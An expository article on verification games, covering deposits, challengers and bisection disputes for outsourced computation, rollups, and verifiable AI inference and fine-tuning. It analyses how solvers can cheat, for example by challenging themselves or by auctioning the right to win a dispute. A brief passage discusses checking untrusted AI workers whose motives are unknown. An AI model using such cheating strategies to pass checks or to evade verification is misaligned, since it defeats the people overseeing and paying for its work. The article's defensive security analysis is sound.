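# Verification games: paying untrusted parties for computation through challenges and deposits

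## Buying a computation you cannot afford to repeat

A verification game lets a buyer with little computing power pay a stranger for a large computation and have reason to trust the answer. The stranger, called the solver, does the work, reports a result and puts down a deposit. The result stands unless someone else, called a challenger, disputes it within a fixed period. In a dispute, the two sides narrow their disagreement to one small step, and a referee who could not have run the whole computation checks that step and decides who loses money. Theorists worked out the idea for cloud computing, and engineers later built it into blockchains, where it is used to secure billions of dollars. More recently, researchers have adapted it to training and running neural networks.

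*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a customer who sends a prompt to a hosted language model and receives only text. The customer cannot tell which model wrote it, whether the provider compressed the model more than it advertised, or whether it cut the answer short. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) points out that providers of fine-tuning services, which adjust an existing model to a client's data, can also take shortcuts, such as skipping some of the data or using different settings. The buyer could check the work by running the job again, but a buyer able to do that would not have needed the provider.

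Suppose a job costs $100 to compute and the buyer pays $120. An honest worker makes a $20 profit, but a worker who invents an answer keeps nearly all of the $120 if nobody notices.

### Four ways to trust an answer

Some results are much easier to check than to produce. Finding the prime factors of a very long number can take enormous effort, while checking a proposed pair takes one multiplication. Mathematical proofs have the same property once someone writes them in a language such as Lean, in which a computer can check every step. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how agents running the company's Claude model took 11 days and about six billion output tokens (the word fragments that language models produce) to write a proof of 13 million lines, which Lean then checked mechanically. A buyer of such a proof doesn't need to trust its author, but does need to trust the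 checking program and be sure that the theorem is the one ordered. For that second reason, Anthropic also had a separate program compare the statement with the version in Lean's main public library. This method is hard to beat when it is available, since checking adds little to the cost of 100. But few jobs are like this. A climate simulation or a trained neural network is a mass of numbers, and nothing in them shows that they came from the right program.

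For such jobs the buyer can hire several workers and accept the most common answer. Three workers spend 300 on computing where one would spend 100, and the buyer pays all three. The method assumes that most workers are right and that their errors are independent. These assumptions are risky with strangers, because one owner may control two of the three workers, or all three may run the same faulty software. Honest workers must also produce identical answers, which differences in hardware can prevent.

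A worker can instead attach a cryptographic proof that a particular program produced the answer. The worker rewrites the computation as a system of equations, fixes all the intermediate values in advance, and answers random questions about them. If any equation is false, the checker will detect it from these responses with overwhelming probability. The check doesn't depend on a second worker being honest, and anyone can repeat it years later. The guarantee depends on cryptographic assumptions and on the proving software being sound.

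The overhead of proving a computation is changing fast. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) puts it at a factor of 1,000 or more for general-purpose proofs. Xia and colleagues give a similar figure for fine-tuning, where proving a single step on models of 3 to 13 billion parameters takes two to four minutes. For inference (running a finished model), Solberg has reduced the factor to between 41 and 50. His system proves a request of 4,096 tokens to a 32-billion-parameter model for 6.4 cents, and one processor core checks the proof in under a minute. However, the proof is more than 100 megabytes long, and it covers a whole-number version of the model whose first choice of next token matches the original's at 86.3% of positions (on standard question sets, two related models lost less than two points). If price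 rises in proportion to computing time, proving a job that costs 100 would cost another 4,100 to 5,000. That may be tolerable for a reply worth a few cents, but not for a long training run, where the factor is still nearer 1,000. Trusted hardware, meaning chips that sign a statement of which code they ran, is much faster, but the buyer has to trust the chip's maker.

Under payment unless challenged, most answers are expected to go undisputed, and the most computation-heavy part of verification runs only when somebody objects. The solver reports a bare answer and locks up a deposit. If nobody objects before the dispute window closes, the buyer pays. If a challenger objects, the two sides search for the first step on which they differ, and the referee recomputes only that step. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) explains that the buyer gets the right result if any single provider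 is honest, whereas a majority vote needs most of them to be. At least two parties must run the program, so the overhead is at least twofold. Arun and colleagues put the total at less than tenfold for machine learning, including the software that makes different machines agree to the last bit. The job that costs 100 would then cost between 200 and 1,000 to compute and check.

To get this saving, the buyer must wait for the challenge window to close before treating the answer as final. Unlike cryptographic proofs, this method also needs at least one capable party to check the results and dispute every wrong one. If nobody checks, a false answer is accepted, so an undisputed answer shows only that nobody objected in time.

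### Fingerprints, contracts and deposits

To settle disputes this way, strangers must be able to hold one another to earlier claims, and they need a neutral party to keep the money.

Hashes meet the first need. A hash function turns data of any size into a short string of fixed length, which is 256 bits in the widely used SHA-256. The same data always gives the same hash, changing even one bit gives an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share a hash. A hash can therefore serve as a commitment. The solver publishes the hash of a file but keeps the file itself private. If the referee later asks for the file, the solver cannot substitute another, because its hash would not match the published one.

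A solver often needs to commit to a million items and later reveal just one. If it published a single hash of the whole list, the referee would need every item to check that one. A Merkle tree avoids this. The solver hashes each item, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until one hash remains. It publishes this last hash, called the root. To prove that an item belongs to the list, the solver reveals the item and the neighbouring hash at each level of the tree. The referee uses these to recompute the path upward and compares the result with the root. For *n* items the path contains about log₂ *n* hashes, so a million items need 20 of them, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. A solver can use one root to commit to the contents of a computer's memory, the weights of a neural network or the balances of a payment system.

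A smart contract can keep the money. A blockchain is a public ledger that many independent computers maintain together, and a smart contract is a program stored on it that can receive funds and pay them out according to its code. Users need not trust any one operator, because the computers that maintain the ledger all repeat the program's steps. That repetition is also the weakness. Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017), in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, observed that Ethereum, the blockchain on which smart contracts first ran, had vast hardware behind it and yet could process no more than an ordinary smartphone. Such a contract cannot run a large job, but it can referee one. (A buyer can also act as referee, with no blockchain involved.)

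Participants on a public blockchain are anonymous and can return under a new name at any time, so a bad reputation does them little harm. Each participant therefore deposits money before taking part, and the contract confiscates it if the referee rules against them.

An optimistic rollup combines all of these parts. Its operators run transactions off Ethereum, where computing is cheaper, and periodically post a claim about the resulting state of everyone's accounts. In the process that Berger, Felten and colleagues describe in *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025), the claim comes with a deposit, and any other party may post a counterclaim. A contract on Ethereum then resolves the dispute, returning the winner's deposit and taking the losers'. The major rollups allow roughly seven days for this.

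### From refereed games to rollups

The theory is older than blockchains. In 1997 Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian studied refereed games, in which two powerful players argue opposite sides of a question before a referee with limited computing power. Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum applied the idea to cloud computing in 2011. In their version, called refereed delegation, the buyer gives the same job to several servers and gets the right answer if at least one of them is honest. Anchuri and colleagues credit the three with the basic procedure that later systems follow, which repeatedly splits the disputed part of a computation until one step is left. The model assumed that at least one server was honest, so it did not need to explain why a server would do the work honestly.

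Teutsch and Reitwießner wrote that in a large public system, a person who loyally checks other people's work without an incentive most likely does not exist. Truebit, the system they designed for Ethereum in 2017, lets anyone post a task, solve it or check it, and assumes only that participants want to maximise their profit. It pays for checking, partly by planting deliberate errors for checkers to find. Cryptographic proofs were a weak alternative at the time. With several of the leading systems, a buyer had to run the same modest matrix multiplication thousands of times before checking the proofs took less work than doing the multiplications directly.

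Arbitrum, whose design appeared in 2018, and later Optimism built dispute procedures of this kind into rollups. Berger and colleagues counted more than $30 billion in the three largest optimistic rollups in February 2025. By 24 October 2026, L2BEAT's *Value Secured* put rollups of every kind at $30.9 billion, but a large part of that sum no longer depended on step-by-step disputes. Base, the largest rollup at $14.9 billion, switched in May 2026 to a mix of trusted hardware and cryptographic proofs, according to L2BEAT's *Base Chain*. Its reasons included the length of disputes and the size of the deposits. The rollups that L2BEAT's *Risk Analysis* still lists with interactive disputes, chiefly Arbitrum One and OP Mainnet, hold about $12.3 billion. These sums measure how much users have entrusted to the systems, which is weaker evidence for the dispute procedures than a record of seriously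 contested disputes would be.

Anchuri and colleagues say that the first proposal to apply refereed delegation to large AI systems appeared in 2024 and included no experiments. Working versions followed in 2025. In February, Arun and colleagues, most of them at the company Gensyn, published Verde, which can trace a dispute over the training of a neural network to a single operation. *TAO*, published that October, accepts any result within a measured tolerance, because honest machines can round numbers differently. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) groups Verde and TAO with Arbitrum and Optimism as optimistic protocols.

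These designs also interest people who want to pay AI systems whose motives they do not know, because payment depends on whether the output survives challenges, not on the worker's sincerity. But the designs still rely on the worker wanting the money. Teutsch and Reitwießner assume that participants will cheat only when cheating is profitable, and an AI system may not fit that assumption.

How much a solver can lose depends on the deposit. Suppose the buyer requires a deposit of 880 for the job that costs 100 and pays 120. A solver who does the work and loses no dispute gets the deposit back and makes a profit of 20 from the 120 payment. A solver who makes up an answer spends almost nothing on computing. It gains 120 if the window closes without a dispute, but loses the 880 and receives no payment if a challenger proves the answer wrong. These outcomes differ by 1,000, and the solver's choice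 depends on how likely it thinks someone is to check.

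## Finding the one step on which two parties disagree

Suppose the solver of the job that costs 100 reports an answer, and a challenger who ran the same program got a different one. The program and its input determine every intermediate state. Since the two parties started from the same state and finished in different ones, there must be at least one step where they agree on the state before it but disagree on the state after it. The dispute protocol finds such a step for the referee to check.

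*Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) turned this observation into a procedure for any efficiently computable function. *Refereed Learning* (2025) traces the setting to Feige and Kilian's refereed games and to a 1988 paper by Feige and co-authors, and adds that these works already treated the players as competitors, each with a reason to expose the other. Canetti and colleagues wanted to replace these theoretical players with ordinary rented machines, so the procedure could not require an honest server to do vastly more work than running the program itself.

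### Narrowing the dispute

Both parties run the program and work out its trace, the list of states it passes through. A state includes everything the next step could depend on, such as the contents of memory and the current position in the program. Teutsch and Reitwießner came up with the same game independently and later adopted much of the earlier design. They describe the search for the disputed step using a trace of *t* steps and a fixed whole number *c* greater than one.

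The solver picks *c* evenly spaced states along the trace, ending with the final state. It builds a Merkle tree over each state and posts the *c* roots. The challenger compares them with the roots from its own trace and replies with *i*, the position of the first root it rejects. The referee checks only that the solver posted *c* roots and that *i* lies between 1 and *c*. The two sides now agree on root *i* − 1 (or on the starting state, if *i* is 1) and disagree on root *i*. They repeat the procedure on the stretch between these two states, which is 1/*c* as long as the previous one, until only a single step remains.

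The solver then reveals the few memory cells that this step reads or writes, together with the Merkle paths that tie them to the roots of the states before and after it. The referee checks the paths, runs the step and compares the result with what the solver committed to. The rest of the tree has to stay the same, so the referee would also notice if the solver had changed memory elsewhere.

A toy program starts with 7 and, at each of eight steps, multiplies by 3 and keeps the last two digits. The correct trace is 7, 21, 63, 89, 67, 1, 3, 9, 27. The solver cheats at step 6, writing 4 instead of 3, continues correctly from there and reports 36. In this example, *c* is 2 and the numbers stand in for their Merkle roots. The solver posts the states after steps 4 and 8, which are 67 and 36, and the challenger rejects the 36. For the second half of the trace, the solver posts the states after steps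 6 and 8, which are 4 and 36, and the challenger rejects the 4. The solver then posts 1 and 4 for steps 5 and 6, and the challenger accepts the 1 and rejects the 4. The referee multiplies 1 by 3, gets 3 and rules against the solver.

The solver could have tried to avoid being caught by posting the correct value, 3, for step 6. The dispute would then have moved to steps 7 and 8, where the solver would have had to get from 3 to 36. Two correct steps lead from 3 to 27, so at least one of the solver's steps would have been wrong.

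A party that is about to lose has an incentive to stop answering, so the rules set a time limit for every move, and a party that misses it loses immediately. In *VerSum*, van den Hooff, Kaashoek and Zeldovich's system for outsourcing computations over large public records such as the Bitcoin ledger, a party also loses immediately if its reply is badly formatted or too large. The referee cannot tell why a reply failed to arrive, so an honest party that loses its connection partway through also loses the dispute.

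### Why the honest party wins

When an honest challenger disputes a false answer, the left end of the disputed stretch starts out correct, because both sides know the input, and the right end is false. This stays true in every round, because the challenger names the first root that differs from its own, which means the root just before it is correct. When only one step remains, the solver has to show that a correct state leads directly to a false one, and it fails because the program allows only one next state.

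An honest solver is also safe from a false accusation. All the roots it posts are correct, so whichever stretch the challenger picks, the dispute ends at a step from one correct state to the next, and the referee confirms it. The challenger can only point to the solver's states, so it cannot introduce a false one.

Any step where the two parties agree on the state before it and disagree on the state after it is enough to prove who is lying. It doesn't have to be the earliest error. Two traces can diverge, match again by chance and diverge a second time, and the search may end at the second divergence.

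In the original setting, the buyer acts as referee and questions both servers. As van den Hooff and colleagues describe, it asks each server for a commitment to its state at the halfway point. If the commitments match, it asks about the three-quarter point, and otherwise about the one-quarter point. It keeps halving the range until one step remains. If the servers claim to have taken different numbers of steps, VerSum's buyer searches up to one step past the end of the shorter trace, by which point the two must differ. If the traces agree up to the end of the shorter one, the buyer checks whether the program should have stopped there. In Truebit, only the solver posts roots, which saves space on the blockchain.

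### What a verdict proves

Arun and colleagues state the guarantee for any number *k* of servers that each report a different answer. If one of them is honest, the referee accepts its answer and obtains proof that the other *k* − 1 were wrong. If all of them are dishonest, the referee still obtains proof against *k* − 1 of them, but accepts the last one's false answer. If they all report the same false answer, no dispute arises.

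A careless challenger can even cause a false answer to be accepted. In the toy example, suppose the challenger rightly suspects the reported 36 but writes 64 instead of 63 at step 2. Its state after step 4 is then 76, so it rejects the solver's correct value of 67 and sends the search into the first half of the trace, where the solver made no mistakes. The referee checks that 21 times 3 is 63 and rules for the solver, although the final answer is wrong. That answer stands unless the rules allow another challenger to try, which is one reason practical systems have to handle many disputes at once.

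With more than two servers, the referee can hold a knockout tournament. Every match eliminates at least one server, so *m* servers need at most *m* − 1 matches, and van den Hooff and colleagues note that matches in the same round can run at the same time. If eight servers dispute a trace that takes 40 exchanges to search, their seven matches need up to 280 exchanges, but the three rounds take only as long as 120. Arun and colleagues simplify the tournament by treating servers that report the same answer as one. However, a saboteur could report the correct answer, play on behalf of its group and lose on purpose, so a cautious referee would eliminate only the server that lost and keep its answer in the tournament as long as another server is willing to defend it.

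Refereed delegation works even if all the dishonest servers conspire, as long as at least one server is honest. Multi-prover proofs, an idea from the same period, also have a weak verifier question several powerful parties, but there all the provers may be lying. The verifier catches them by questioning them separately, as a detective does with suspects in different rooms. If the provers can communicate during the questioning, they can coordinate their answers, and the verifier may not catch them. *Specular* (2022), a design for an optimistic rollup, describes the servers as non-colluding, but refereed delegation only needs one of them to stay out of any conspiracy.

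Whether it is reasonable to assume that at least one server is honest depends on how the buyer finds its servers. Van den Hooff and colleagues have in mind a buyer who picks independent operators it believes to be honest, but worries that an attacker might compromise or coerce some of them. The attacker would have to capture every server. On an open network where anybody can register, one party may own all the servers from the start.

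### Rounds and bytes

Each round divides the disputed stretch by *c*, so the search takes log *t* / log *c* rounds. In each round the solver posts *c* hashes and the challenger posts one small number. If a hash has σ bits, the search puts (log *t* / log *c*) × (*c*σ + log *c*) bits on the blockchain, with logarithms to base 2. For a program of 2⁴⁰ steps, which is about 1.1 trillion, and 256-bit hashes, this gives:

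| Roots per round (*c*) | Rounds | Bytes posted during the search |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 2,565 |
| 4 | 20 | 2,565 |
| 16 | 10 | 5,125 |
| 1,024 | 4 | 131,077 |

Moving from two roots to four cuts the number of rounds in half without using more space. Moving to 16 cuts it in half again but doubles the space. Beyond that, each halving takes much more space, and posting a hash of every state at once would take 35 terabytes. A large *c* is still sensible when delay matters more than storage. When there are fewer than 100 hashes to compare, Arun and colleagues skip bisection and have each party send the whole list in one message.

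The last step adds 2 × ((2σ + 1) log *s* + 5 + *p*) bits in Teutsch and Reitwießner's estimate, where *s* is the size of the program's memory in bits and *p* is the size of the machine's internal state. The factor of 2 accounts for the two states the solver opens, and 2σ + 1 accounts for the two hashes and one direction bit at each level of a Merkle path. With a gigabyte of memory and an internal state of 64 bits, this comes to about 4,250 bytes. A dispute over a trillion steps with *c* = 16 therefore leaves under ten kilobytes on the blockchain, excluding the program and its input, which the estimate assumes are already there. Only the disputed cells of the solver's working memory become public.

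### Quin and the cost of replaying a trace

The two parties do nearly all the work in a dispute. A party needs the state halfway through the computation to post its root, but nobody can store a trillion copies of a gigabyte of memory. Hashing every state as the program runs is also impractical, because a step that changes one cell changes every hash between that cell and the root. If a gigabyte of memory is split into single bits, that is 33 hashes, which take far longer to compute than the step itself. So the parties either save some states and replay the rest when a dispute arises, or prepare for disputes in advance, which adds work to every job.

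Canetti and colleagues' prototype, Quin, used replaying. They adapted the protocol from Turing machines, which are simple theoretical computers, to the x86 instructions of ordinary PCs, so that Quin could resolve disputes over existing Windows programs. They used a Merkle tree to describe the running process's memory. After testing Quin with several parameter settings on live commercial clouds, they judged it practical, and efficient for both the servers and the buyer. However, Van den Hooff and colleagues point out that a single dispute in this scheme can take as long as the entire computation. Quin also has to start over whenever the input changes, because a small change early on can alter all of the memory that follows.

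VerSum, published in 2014, has its servers record every function call and return before any dispute arises. Its programs consist of functions whose results depend only on their arguments. To decide a dispute, the buyer finds the last entry on which two records agree and works out the next one itself. The search takes at most 60 steps, and van den Hooff and colleagues measured a whole dispute as taking under a second with the data already in memory. A server took 25 hours to turn 14 gigabytes of Bitcoin data into 365 gigabytes of records, whereas the developers of an ordinary Bitcoin program reported processing about two-thirds as much data in 4.5 hours. Because it kept these records, the server could then add a new block of transactions in just over a second.

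Saving states at several levels of detail is a compromise between these two. Arun and colleagues have each party save *N* checkpoints during the original run. The first comparison singles out one interval, and the parties rerun only that interval, saving *N* finer checkpoints within it, and so on. In total, each party repeats 1/*N* + 1/*N*² + 1/*N*³ + … of the original run, which adds up to 1/(*N* − 1). This is a little over 5% of the run with 20 checkpoints and about 1% with 100, which take five times the storage. Saving the parameters of an eight-billion-parameter language model takes a few hundred gigabytes with 20 checkpoints and a few terabytes with 100. Arbitrum's current dispute protocol, BoLD, also works in levels. According to Arbitrum's *How BoLD bisection works*, the parties bisect over blocks, then over big steps and finally over small steps, and a contract checks the one small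 step that remains.

### Shorter games for particular problems

Bisection works for any program because it requires only that the program run in steps. Some problems have enough structure for a much shorter game. In *How to verify computation with a rational network*, Jain, Saxena and colleagues (2016) describe a two-move game for matrix multiplication, and Teutsch and Reitwießner use that game to introduce Truebit's general protocol.

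The solver claims that the product of matrices *A* and *B* is *C*. Each entry of *C* should be the sum of *n* products, each multiplying a number in a row of *A* by the matching number in a column of *B*. The challenger names an entry it disputes and posts its own running totals for that sum, starting from 0. The referee checks that the list starts at 0 and that its last number differs from the solver's entry. To defend itself, the solver must point to a step that the challenger computed wrongly, and the referee checks that step with one multiplication and one addition.

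If the row is (2, 3, 1) and the column is (4, 1, 5), the correct entry is 8 + 3 + 5 = 16. If the solver claims 17, the challenger posts the running totals 0, 8, 11, 16, and the solver can find no error in them. If the solver correctly claims 16, a dishonest challenger has to post a list that ends in a different number, such as 0, 8, 12, 17. The solver points to the 12, and the referee confirms that 8 + 3 is 11. The reasoning is the same as for bisection, except that the challenger lays out the trace and the solver looks for the bad step.

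Jain and colleagues describe such games by three quantities: the number of rounds, the amount of data the players may write in each round, and the time the referee needs to check a move. For *n* × *n* matrices with entries from a fixed finite field (a number system with finitely many elements), these are 2, about *n*, and a power of log *n*. The referee's time is small because the referee looks up only the numbers it needs instead of reading the whole list. They give another two-move game for finding the items that two lists share. The challenger points to an item that the answer wrongly omits or includes, and the solver must reply with the positions where the item can be found.

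The structure of a problem can also help the challenger. Suppose a solver claims that *C* is the product of two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, *A* and *B*. A challenger could redo the whole calculation, which takes a billion multiplications by the schoolbook method. Jain and colleagues suggest building the game around a test due to Freivalds instead. The challenger picks a random column of numbers *x*, multiplies it by *B* and then by *A*, and compares the result with *C* times *x*. This takes three million multiplications. If *C* is wrong, the two results are likely to differ in some row, and a few repetitions make it very unlikely that the error is missed. The challenger can then recompute that row of the product, with another million multiplications, to find the wrong entry. For this problem, checking takes hundreds of times less computation than solving, an advantage that a general-purpose dispute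 protocol cannot offer.

The journal paper that followed Quin, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), includes a one-round protocol for computations that log-space uniform NC circuits can carry out. These are roughly the computations that split into many parallel parts, finish in a few layers and have a layout regular enough for a simple program to describe. The protocol uses arithmetisation, which rewrites logical operations as polynomials over a finite field. Two different polynomials of low degree have the same value at very few points, so a question about a randomly chosen point will almost always separate a true claim from a false one. The security is statistical, so even a liar with unlimited computing power has only a small chance of success. With a single server, every one-round protocol known at the time was secure only against liars with limited computing power. The restriction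 to shallow circuits is severe because it generally excludes long simulations in which each step needs the result of the step before. For those, the parties have to go back to bisection.

### Where the search can fail

The proof that the honest party wins assumes that each root corresponds to exactly one state. A solver that knew two different states with the same root could get the challenger to agree to the root and then open it as the wrong state. The referee would run the step correctly from a false starting point and approve the result. Teutsch and Reitwießner note that if hash length stays fixed while tasks grow, accidental collisions eventually become likely, so the hash length limits how large a computation the game can secure. They suggest using longer hashes, having the referee check more states at the end, or posting complete states, which removes the risk but is much more expensive.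 With 256-bit hashes, an accidental collision is very unlikely. A trace of 2⁴⁰ states with a gigabyte of memory each involves at most about 2⁷⁴ hashes, and the usual estimate puts the chance of any two colliding at around one in 10³³. A practical method of constructing collisions deliberately would make this attack possible, and would also break many other systems that rely on the hash function.

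If a program can behave differently on two honest runs, the protocol punishes an innocent party. Two honest parties will get different traces if the program reads the clock, draws fresh random numbers or depends on which of two parallel threads finishes first. The search will lead them to a step where they differ, and the referee will punish whichever of them doesn't match its own run. Designers usually prevent this by making all such choices part of the input, for example by fixing the seed of the random number generator. Differences in how machines round decimal numbers are harder to remove, and matter most for neural networks. The format of the trace has to be fixed as well. Van den Hooff and colleagues found that VerSum must reject a correct record stored in a wrongly shaped hash tree. Otherwise two servers could have different roots and both be right, and the search would end without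 finding a party at fault.

The challenger also needs the input. If the solver published only a hash of it, the solver could report any result, because nobody else could build the trace and identify the wrong root. The referee can't settle a complaint about missing data, because it can't tell whether the solver withheld the data or the challenger is lying, and the solver can release the data just after the complaint. The data must therefore be public before the dispute window opens. Truebit's protocol assumes that the task is already on the blockchain, and optimistic rollups publish their transaction data for the same reason.

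Finally, the trace can be too long for the challenger to replay. The referee's work grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, but the challenger has to run the whole program, and a dispute adds considerably more work. Teutsch and Reitwießner warn that a job can be feasible while a dispute over it is not, and that few people would enter a game they didn't expect to live to finish. Challengers can sometimes share the work. Jain and colleagues allow for a version in which a fixed fraction of the participants each check a part of the solution, and if the solver publishes its intermediate states, different challengers can replay different stretches. If each challenger has to replay the whole trace, the dispute window must be long enough for the slowest challenger the buyer is counting on. If the solver needed a week, a challenger with a tenth of the computing power needs ten weeks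 to check the result.

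## Deposits, fines and a challenger who is secretly the solver

A dispute can expose a false answer, but the buyer would rather not receive one, so the deposit must be large enough that a solver would expect to lose money by cheating.

### When honesty pays

Let *R* be the fee, *k* the cost of doing the computation, *D* the deposit and *p* the probability that a challenger proves a false answer wrong. Let *B* be any benefit the solver gets from outside the contract if its false answer stands. An honest solver earns *R* − *k*. A solver that invents an answer gains *R* + *B* if it gets away with it and loses *D* if it doesn't, so on average it earns (1 − *p*)(*R* + *B*) − *pD*. Honesty pays at least as well as cheating when

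*p* ≥ (*B* + *k*) / (*R* + *B* + *D*).

For the job that costs 100 and pays 120, with a deposit of 880 and no outside benefit, this is 100/1,000, or 10%. At 10%, a cheating solver expects to lose 88 of its deposit and 12 of its fee, a total of 100, which is what it saves by not doing the work.

Now suppose the answer also decides whether a friend of the solver receives 9,000, and the two will share the money. With *B* = 9,000 the required probability is 9,100/10,000, or 91%. The buyer can ask for a larger deposit instead, but this gets expensive if few people check:

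| Outside benefit *B* | Detection needed with a deposit of 880 | Deposit needed at 10% detection | Deposit needed at 50% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 880 | 80 |
| 900 | 53% | 8,980 | 980 |
| 9,000 | 91% | 81,880 | 9,080 |
| 90,000 | 99% | 810,880 | 90,080 |

The buyer can use this table only if it knows *B*, and often it doesn't, because the solver may have bet on the outcome or taken a bribe from a stranger. Teutsch and Reitwießner concede that in Truebit no "penalty scheme can deter all such attacks", because the system cannot estimate what a false result is worth elsewhere on Ethereum. For high-stakes jobs, they expect people with a financial interest in the answer to check it themselves.

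Some analyses leave this problem out. *A Protocol for Trustless Verification Under Uncertainty* (2025) calculates the expected loss from a wrong result as the probability of a challenge times the solver's deposit, and concludes that telling the truth is the solver's best strategy whatever others do. In the running example that loss is 88, which would not deter a solver with a 90% chance of gaining 9,000.

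Some attackers profit even when a challenger catches them. Teutsch and Reitwießner imagine a time-sensitive job whose result controls a payout of 1,000 ether, while the solver's deposit is only 10 ether. The party about to lose the 1,000 ether could pose as a solver and submit nonsense to cause a delay. More checking doesn't help, since the attacker expects to lose the dispute. The deposit has to be about as large as the delay is worth to the attacker, and in Truebit the buyer has to work out that figure.

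Guessing also weakens the deterrent. If the job has a yes-or-no answer, a solver that guesses at random is right half the time, and a challenger who checks a lucky guess finds nothing wrong. To keep the chance of detection at 10%, someone has to check 20% of the answers.

### One deposit, many jobs

The condition above covers a single job, but a company that serves a language model may answer thousands of requests a day against one deposit. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) studies such services whose providers deposit ether that already helps to secure Ethereum. The protocol re-runs a random sample of requests and, when it finds cheating, takes only a fraction of the deposit. The buyer pays on delivery, so a provider keeps its fee even if a later check finds that it cheated.

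Suppose a provider has deposited 1,000, the protocol checks 10% of jobs, and each detected fraud costs the provider a fifth of its remaining deposit. Using a cheaper model saves the provider 20 per job. At first the expected fine is also 20, so cheating gains nothing. After one detection the deposit falls to 800 and the expected fine to 16, and after two they fall to 640 and 12.80. The saving is still 20, so cheating becomes more profitable with each detection.

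Shang and colleagues consider a system that checks 1% of jobs and fines cheaters a fifth of their deposit, where a provider has a 95% chance of still being in business the next day. They find that the deposit must be 3.8% larger than the one-job condition requires. The extra amount grows without limit as the chance of staying in business approaches 100%. Using the parameters of three existing designs, they estimate that a provider would earn between 1.5% and 8.2% more by cheating than by working honestly.

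Taking the whole deposit at the first offence closes the gap, because a cheat then loses all its future business as well. Operators avoid this because two honest machines can produce different text from the same model, and a false alarm would then wipe out an honest provider. Shang and colleagues propose raising the checking rate and the fines for providers with suspicious records, and delaying withdrawals of deposits. In their simulations this cut the profit from cheating by 31% to 54%. (A rule that makes the provider top up its deposit before taking another job would also close the gap in their model.)

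### Getting the deposit back under another name

A solver that loses a dispute loses its deposit, and part of that money goes to the winning challenger as a reward. On an open network, the solver can also be the challenger and so get that part back. Posing as several parties is called a Sybil attack.

*Hollow Victory* (Lee, 2025) describes how a solver in an optimistic rollup can secretly challenge itself. The solver posts a false result, which is accepted if nobody objects. If an honest challenger objects, the solver opens a second dispute from another account that it controls. It finishes this dispute quickly because it plays both sides, and it delays each move against the honest challenger for as long as the rules allow. The second account therefore wins first and collects the reward. If the winner receives a share α of the deposit *D*, the fraud costs the solver only (1 − α)*D*.

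The false result still fails, so the buyer is safe this time. But the honest challenger has paid to check the answer and received nothing, so it may not bother next time. The solver can also afford to keep trying. If it can always recover the reward this way, (1 − α)*D* replaces *D* in the honesty condition. In the running example with no outside benefit, the detection probability needed to deter cheating rises from 10% to 18% if α is a half, 48% if it is 90%, and 83% if the winner gets everything, since a failed fraud then costs the solver only the fee it would have earned.

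A contract can deter a solver from challenging itself by burning, or destroying, part of the deposit, though most dispute systems don't do this. Teutsch and Reitwießner give challengers at most half of a cheating solver's deposit, partly for this reason. With a deposit of 880, a solver that challenges itself then loses at least 440. Giving the rest to the buyer instead of burning it would compensate the victim, but it would fail if the buyer and the solver were the same person, trying to get a false result onto the public record, because that person would get the money back.

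Burning part of a deposit leaves less to pay honest challengers. Lee reports that most rollups promise the winner nearly all of the deposit. According to its documentation, Arbitrum guarantees only 1%, although the organisation that governs it can award more. The low guarantee limits what a solver can count on recovering by challenging itself, but also what an honest challenger can count on earning.

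### Selling the right to win

A solver without a second account can still recover money. If several challengers have opened disputes, only the first to finish gets the reward, and the solver influences which one that is. Lee describes a smart contract through which the solver could auction first place. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The solver puts up a sum equal to the reward, and the winner receives that sum if the solver fails to let them finish first.

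Suppose the deposit is 880, the winner's share is 90%, and each side has staked another 50 on the dispute. The reward is then 792 + 50 = 842. Lee assumes that challengers value it almost equally, at random amounts within a narrow band of width μ below the full reward. If *n* of them bid, the solver loses on average

(1 − α)*D* + 2μ/(*n* + 1).

With five bidders and a band of 30, this comes to 88 + 10 = 98. The winning challenger keeps 5 on average, although it may have spent 100 re-running the job. As more challengers bid, the solver's loss falls towards 88, the amount it would lose by challenging itself. Raising the reward to attract challengers also helps the solver, because challengers give up the increase in their bids.

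The attack depends on challengers choosing to bid. Lee concludes that they will if μ is more than *n* + 1 times the cost of taking part, but this counts only the winner's gain. In the example, Lee's condition would allow a cost of up to 5. A challenger with one chance in five of winning expects to gain only 1, so bidding makes sense only if it costs less than 1. Auctions with many bidders are therefore harder to set up than Lee's condition suggests. When only one challenge exists at first, a second bidder needs μ to be more than six times the cost of taking part, rather than the three times Lee requires.

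The first of Lee's two proposed remedies is to hold the reward until every dispute over the result has ended, then pay it by a rule fixed in advance, for example to whoever challenged first. Finishing first then earns nothing, so the solver has no position to sell. But pending transactions on a blockchain are usually public, so someone who sees an honest challenge can copy it and pay to have the copy recorded first. Challengers may therefore need to send their transactions through private channels.

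The other remedy is to hide the challenges. Each potential challenger first posts a hash of its decision, the block concerned and a random number, and reveals these only after the deadline for commitments. The solver then has to decide whether to challenge itself before it knows whether anyone else will. If it does and nobody else challenges, it has exposed its own fraud, which would otherwise have succeeded. This works only if the rules punish anyone who commits and then doesn't reveal. Otherwise the solver can commit every time, wait for the others to reveal, and reveal its own challenge only if one of them has challenged. The scheme also takes two transactions per decision. Posting a commitment can itself reveal an intention to challenge, so Lee suggests regular tests in which challengers have to post commitments anyway.

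### A floor and a ceiling for the reward

Burning too much makes honest challengers lose money, and burning too little lets a cheating solver recover its money. Lee, Nguyen and Lee (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols*, ask whether any value of α avoids both problems.

Lee and colleagues consider *N* challengers, of whom *A*, fewer than half, are working with the solver. Checking an answer and completing a dispute costs a challenger at most *C*. When a challenger proves fraud, the winners share a fraction α of the deposit *D* equally, and the contract burns the rest. Lee and colleagues require that no honest challenger should expect to lose money by challenging a false result, and that the solver and its accomplices together lose at least a fraction η of the deposit.

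If all *N* challengers win a share, each receives α*D*/*N*. This has to cover *C*, which gives the floor:

α ≥ *NC*/*D*.

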